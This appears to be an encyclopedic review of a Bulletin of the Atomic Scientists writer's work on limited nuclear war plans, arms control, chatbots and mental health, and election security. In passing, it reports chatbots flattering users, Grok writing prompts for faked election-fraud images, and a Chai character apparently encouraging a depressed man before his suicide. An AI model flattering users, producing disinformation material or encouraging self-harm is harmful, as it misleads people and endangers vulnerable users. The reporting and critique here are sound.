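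### Two hundred missiles and nine hundred

Kaplan describes how Frank Miller, a civilian official in the Defense Department, examined the American war plan in the 1980s and found an absurd amount of overkill. The plan assigned some 700 weapons to Moscow, and 17 to an Arctic airbase that was too cold to use for three-quarters of the year. Miller also wanted to know whether the limited options were really limited, so he had an intelligence analyst work out how many missiles had to be in the air before Soviet early-warning radar would show them as one big blob. The analyst's answer was 200, and the smallest limited option at the time used 900.

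So the smallest "limited" strike was four and a half times the size that would have looked to the Soviet Union like an all-out attack. The whole idea depended on Soviet leaders recognizing restraint and responding in kind, but even leaders who wanted to do that could not have recognized a strike that large as limited. Miller got the plan changed so that a president could fire, say, 20 missiles. That fixed the radar problem but not the larger one, because an enemy who can count 20 missiles still has to guess whether hundreds more are coming. Kaplan said nobody ever really proved that the Soviets were interested in fighting by these rules, or able to.

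Stover then asked, "But do limited nuclear options actually make us safer?" Kaplan gave two answers and did not choose between them. Limited options might make it possible to stop a nuclear war before it escalates out of control, but a president who thinks he can get away with a small strike, especially with low-yield warheads, may be more willing to order one.

Both answers can be true, and then it matters which effect is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear strikes would lead to all-out war nine times in ten without limited options and six times in ten with them. If having the options also made a president twice as likely to strike, the overall risk of all-out war would rise by a third. Supporters would reply that a more believable threat also makes an enemy less likely to attack. Nobody has good estimates of these effects, since no war has involved nuclear strikes by both sides.

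Stover also asked when a low-yield nuclear warhead could do a job that a powerful conventional weapon could not. Kaplan named no such case but described a war game from the Obama years in which Russia attacked NATO and used a small nuclear weapon. The deputies on the National Security Council wanted to keep fighting with conventional weapons and rally the world against Russia. Their bosses, the cabinet secretaries and military chiefs, overruled them, arguing that American credibility required a nuclear response, though they could not say what it should hit.

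Kaplan didn't really answer one of Stover's best questions, which was how much of nuclear planning comes down to guessing what people like Vladimir Putin or Kim Jong-un are thinking, and whether Americans are "that good at it." Limited nuclear options depend on this kind of guess. Kaplan talked instead about a Senate hearing on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. The published interview includes no follow-up, but the Bulletin condensed it, so Stover may have pressed him.

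In the 2018 report, Stover called the new low-yield warhead that the Trump administration was planning "dangerous" and arguably more likely to make strategists think they could win a nuclear war. Kaplan's second answer is close to this, but he also gave the first one, and he said that nuclear deterrence "really does work to some degree." He had little hope of abolishing the weapons. These views on deterrence are Kaplan's and not necessarily Stover's.

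### Arms control in 2026

Stover and Kaplan both worried about the future of the New START treaty with Russia. She reported experts' fears that Trump would let it lapse in February 2021, and Kaplan told her that failing to extend it would be "a terrible thing." It lasted another five years, until February 5, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), Trump did not take up a Russian proposal that both sides respect the treaty's central limits for one more year, and said he wanted talks that included China. The Kremlin said the next day that the two countries had agreed to start new arms control talks quickly, according to the Butler Eagle's *Russia and U.S. discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026). But that month the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found that the two countries were not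 actively negotiating new limits and that, for the first time in decades, neither arsenal was under legally binding limits.

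## A 2023 article on chatbots and mental health

Stover's main article about AI is *Will AI make us crazy?* (Stover, 2023), which the Bulletin published on September 11, 2023. She argued that chatbots, programs that converse with people in ordinary language, might damage people's mental health, and that hardly anyone was looking into it because health experts mostly saw AI as a tool for treatment. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT ten months earlier, and it had an estimated 100 million users within two months. The article ran in the magazine's issue on AI. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) credited the issue's introduction to ChatGPT, writing on Mecklin's behalf. When the magazine turned 80, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) included the article in a selection from its archive, along with her report on *The Day After*.

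### Misaligned AI and Lanier's "insanity"

Stover began with recent warnings that a "malevolently misaligned" AI could overpower and destroy humanity. A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers or users did not intend, and it could do great damage in the process even without ill will.

She then cited a different fear from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known as the "godfather of virtual reality." He had told The Guardian that the real danger was that people would use technology to become "mutually unintelligible" and would "die through insanity, essentially."

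Stover neither endorsed nor rebutted the first warning. She mentioned it only once more, as the view "at one extreme" of the fears about AI. Lanier, not Stover, called the other danger the real one, and the article gives readers no basis for choosing between them. Chatbots could make people miserable whether or not a later AI system escapes human control.

The article also uses the word "crazy" in several senses. Sometimes Stover meant clinical illness, such as depression, and sometimes addiction. Lanier meant a society whose members no longer understand one another, which could happen to people with no diagnosis. Most of Stover's statistics are about clinical illness, so they do little to support her most alarming conclusions, which are about Lanier's kind of insanity.

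### Mental illness and social media

Her argument starts from the claim that mental illness has been rising in the United States for at least a generation. Several of her figures can't show a rise because they come from a single year. In a 2021 government survey, 5.5 percent of adults, and 11.4 percent of those aged 18 to 25, had had a serious mental illness in the past year. More than 20 percent of adolescents had had a major depressive episode. Her suicide figures do cover a longer period, with the rate rising by about 36 percent between 2000 and 2021.

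ChatGPT came too late to explain any of this, and Stover did not blame it. She pointed to smartphones and online life, which many experts consider key factors. The suicide figures do not fit that explanation well. They start in 2000, before Facebook or the iPhone existed, and according to a CNN headline in Stover's reference list, 2021 ended "two years of decline." One of those years was 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home with their screens. But a rate for the whole population is a crude measure of what happens to teenagers, and social media could have worsened an existing trend.

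Her better evidence comes from the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on social media. It cited a study of 12- to 15-year-olds in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. This correlation does not establish that social media was the cause, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones, or trouble at home may cause both the unhappiness and the scrolling. In her abstract for the journal edition, Stover wrote only that experts had pointed to "a correlation" between declining mental health and time online, which is more accurate than the article's phrase "key factors."

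Stover acknowledged that the Surgeon General did not mention chatbots. To connect them with social media, she relied on a letter to Nature by David Greenfield, of the Center for Internet & Technology Addiction, and Shivan Bhavnani, of an institute that invests in mental health. They thought a chatbot could learn a user's interests and moods, which a social media platform could then use to target vulnerable people. In their example, a chatbot recommends a video in which avatars of the user's friends and family endorse an unhealthy diet. They expected such content to be especially addictive and to displace sleep, exercise and time with other people. The mechanism is plausible, but the passages Stover quoted are predictions without data.

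She also retold a story from Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator who was sponsoring a bill to stop social media companies from using algorithms to boost content to teenagers. A group of teenagers told him that the algorithms were essential to their lives, and a teacher whispered afterward that the children didn't realize how addicted they were. The story describes one conversation, comes from a politician who was promoting a bill, and concerns TikTok and YouTube rather than chatbots.

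### Attachment to companion chatbots

Stover cited a 2022 study of people's attachment to Replika, a companion chatbot (one offered as a friend, partner or confidant). Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina analyzed in-depth interviews with 14 users and concluded that people who are distressed and lack human company can become attached to a chatbot if they feel it gives them emotional support, encouragement and security. They thought such chatbots could be useful in therapy but might also cause addiction and harm intimate relationships.

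Interviews like these are a good way to learn how an attachment forms, but 14 people are far too few to show how often it happens or how often it does harm. Even if the researchers had picked 14 users at random and found no one with a problem, the rate among all users could have been nearly 20 percent. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these people would have been better or worse off without Replika.

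In a much larger trial released in 2025, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The clearest pattern was that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people.

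Stover would have expected that pattern, but the evidence for it has the same weakness as the social media data. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and let participants choose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. The trial gives some support to her concern about heavy users, and very little to the idea that chatbots make the average user ill.

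### False answers

Stover next explained why chatbots hallucinate. Developers train them on enormous amounts of internet text, chosen more for quantity than quality, and the programs generate answers from the probabilities of how words usually go together. The answers sound like human writing, whether or not they are true. When The New York Times asked the three leading chatbots when the newspaper had first reported on artificial intelligence, all three repeatedly gave detailed and wrong answers.

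Stover sensibly argued that chatbots are risky partly because they are usually right, which leads people to trust them too much. They sound just as confident when they are wrong, and they have no facial expressions to reveal the mistake. Her best example of misplaced trust is in a passage on cheating. A Texas professor failed an entire class after ChatGPT, which he had used incorrectly, claimed to have written every student's essay.

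Developers hoped to reduce hallucinations by having people rate a chatbot's answers and training it on the ratings. Stover found it ironic that the machines would need human help. Ed Would, a reader who commented on the article, saw a more serious problem. ChatGPT had asked him what he thought of an answer, but he pointed out that he wouldn't have needed to ask the question if he could judge the answer. Using expert ratings would partly solve this problem, but ratings from ordinary users may well reward answers that merely sound good.

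Stover then went further, arguing that chatbot answers might crowd out information written by people, fake videos would become more convincing, and it might eventually be impossible to tell fact from fiction, "which could prove maddening. Literally." She offered no evidence that confusion about facts causes mental illness. Her claim about telling fact from fiction is easier to check, and researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, checked it for American elections in 2026. One of them, Lawrence Norden, described the results to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

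The researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories about elections and repeatedly questioned the major chatbots. Every chatbot disputed every theory, often while praising the user's patriotism. Norden had feared that they would end up agreeing, since they tend to flatter their users. Half of all the responses still contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so not all of the bad citations were hallucinations.

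Fake content was a bigger problem. Most of the chatbots refused to write a hundred prompts for generating false evidence of election fraud, but Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, wrote them. Every image tool the team tried then produced at least some deceptive pictures. Norden called the chatbots "uniformly bad" at recognizing AI-made images, including ones they had generated themselves. Stover had written in 2023 that no tool could reliably distinguish AI-generated content from human work, and that was still true of these chatbots three years later. She was too pessimistic about the chatbots' answers, at least on well-known falsehoods. Norden cautioned that the chatbots might not keep pushing back on these.

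### Thinking for oneself

Stover finally argued that people who let chatbots think for them will lose the ability to think for themselves. She cited Robert Hanna, an independent philosopher, who worried less about students cheating than about their refusing to think and write at all. He compared handing these tasks to a chatbot with taking drugs to be happy instead of achieving happiness by doing hard things. Stover added that the refusal to think "could cause cognitive impairment." Returning to Lanier, she wrote that people who no longer need to acquire knowledge or express thoughts might find it impossible to understand one another.

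The only support for this step is Hanna's essay on the blogging site Medium. People who think less for themselves also won't necessarily understand each other less. If millions take their opinions and phrases from the same few chatbots, they might understand each other all too well. That would also be a loss, but a different one from the loss Lanier described. A more modest version of her claim, that students who never write essays won't become good at writing them, is easier to believe.

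### Chatbots as therapists

Stover wrote at length about the benefits. People have been confiding in chatbots since 1966, when the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built a digital therapist called Eliza as a spoof and was alarmed to find that people liked it. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could be alone with it. By 2023 millions of people were using Replika and similar programs for conversation and comfort, and mental health start-ups had recently attracted more venture capital than apps for any other medical issue.

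Stover noted that chatbots are cheaper than a therapist and available at any hour to any number of people. They can remind patients to take their medication, and some people are more comfortable talking to a program than to a doctor. She also wrote that chatbots are good at analyzing patient data and might spot risks that people miss. Her example was a Vanderbilt University study of adult patients at a major hospital, in which an algorithm combined with face-to-face screening predicted suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts better than the screening alone.

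The Vanderbilt study is good evidence for machine learning in hospitals, but it has almost nothing to do with chatbots, because the algorithm calculated a risk and did not talk to anyone. Better prediction helps patients only if the hospital does something useful for those the algorithm identifies.

A trial published in 2025 addressed the question more directly. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, on 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half of them used it for four weeks while the others waited. Among participants with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by about 6 points in the Therabot group and by less than 3 in the waiting group. The difference is large enough to matter to patients, but some of it may have come from simply getting attention, because the waiting group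 had no other treatment in the meantime.

Stover worried most that people who need professional help would turn to chatbots not designed to provide it. Therabot's success does not resolve that concern, because the Dartmouth researchers had trained their program for therapy and monitored its conversations. Stover's example was a Belgian man, identified as Pierre, who was depressed and anxious about climate change. He died by suicide after confiding for six weeks in a character on an app called Chai. His wife believed that he would not have died without the chatbot's encouragement. She may be right, but he was already ill, and nobody can establish the cause of a death like this from one family's account.

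Similar allegations later reached American courts. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. These lawsuits contain one side's allegations and don't establish how common such harm is, but they make Stover's choice of subject look farsighted, since she had raised the danger of unsupervised chatbots more than a year before Garcia sued.

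### The AI best friend

Stover ended the article with a prediction by Chai's maker that half of all people would have an AI best friend within two years. She quoted it without comment, and just after the account of Pierre's death, it reads as a warning. The prediction was also a sales pitch to investors and customers.

The prediction almost certainly failed. Its two-year period ended in about September 2025, and nearly a year later Norden told Hendrix that about half of Americans used chatbots and one in four used one daily. For the prediction to have come true in the United States, practically every user, including people who only look things up, would have to consider a chatbot a best friend.

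### Election security and later work

Stover's interview with Norden came out two years before the Brennan Center's tests. It was part of a magazine issue on elections, democracy and the information ecosystem, which Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) announced that September. Although the Bulletin files it under AI, the interview was mostly about ballots, how officials count them, and why it would be so hard to produce a false result.

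The main reason is paper records. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How to protect elections and democracy in a critical year* (2024), 99 percent of polling places had paper printouts of each electronic vote, which was not the case a decade or so earlier. If someone tampers with a machine or it breaks down, officials can audit its total against the paper or recount all the paper. A forger would therefore have to change both the electronic record and the matching paper ballots. In 2026 Norden told Hendrix that Louisiana was really the only exception left, but that the federal government had withdrawn much of its help with election security.

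Paper records protect the count, but they can't make people believe it. In that respect, the interview complements Stover's 2023 article, where she worried that convincing AI fakes would make it even harder for Americans who already disagreed about basic facts to agree.

In December 2025 she returned to AI more briefly in "Insights from emerging experts on nuclear weapons and AI," a selection from that year's submissions to "Voices of Tomorrow," the magazine's feature for rising experts. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, most of the writers covered nuclear risk, in pieces that included an explainer on the film *A House of Dynamite* and an analysis of how to confront Russia's nuclear threats.
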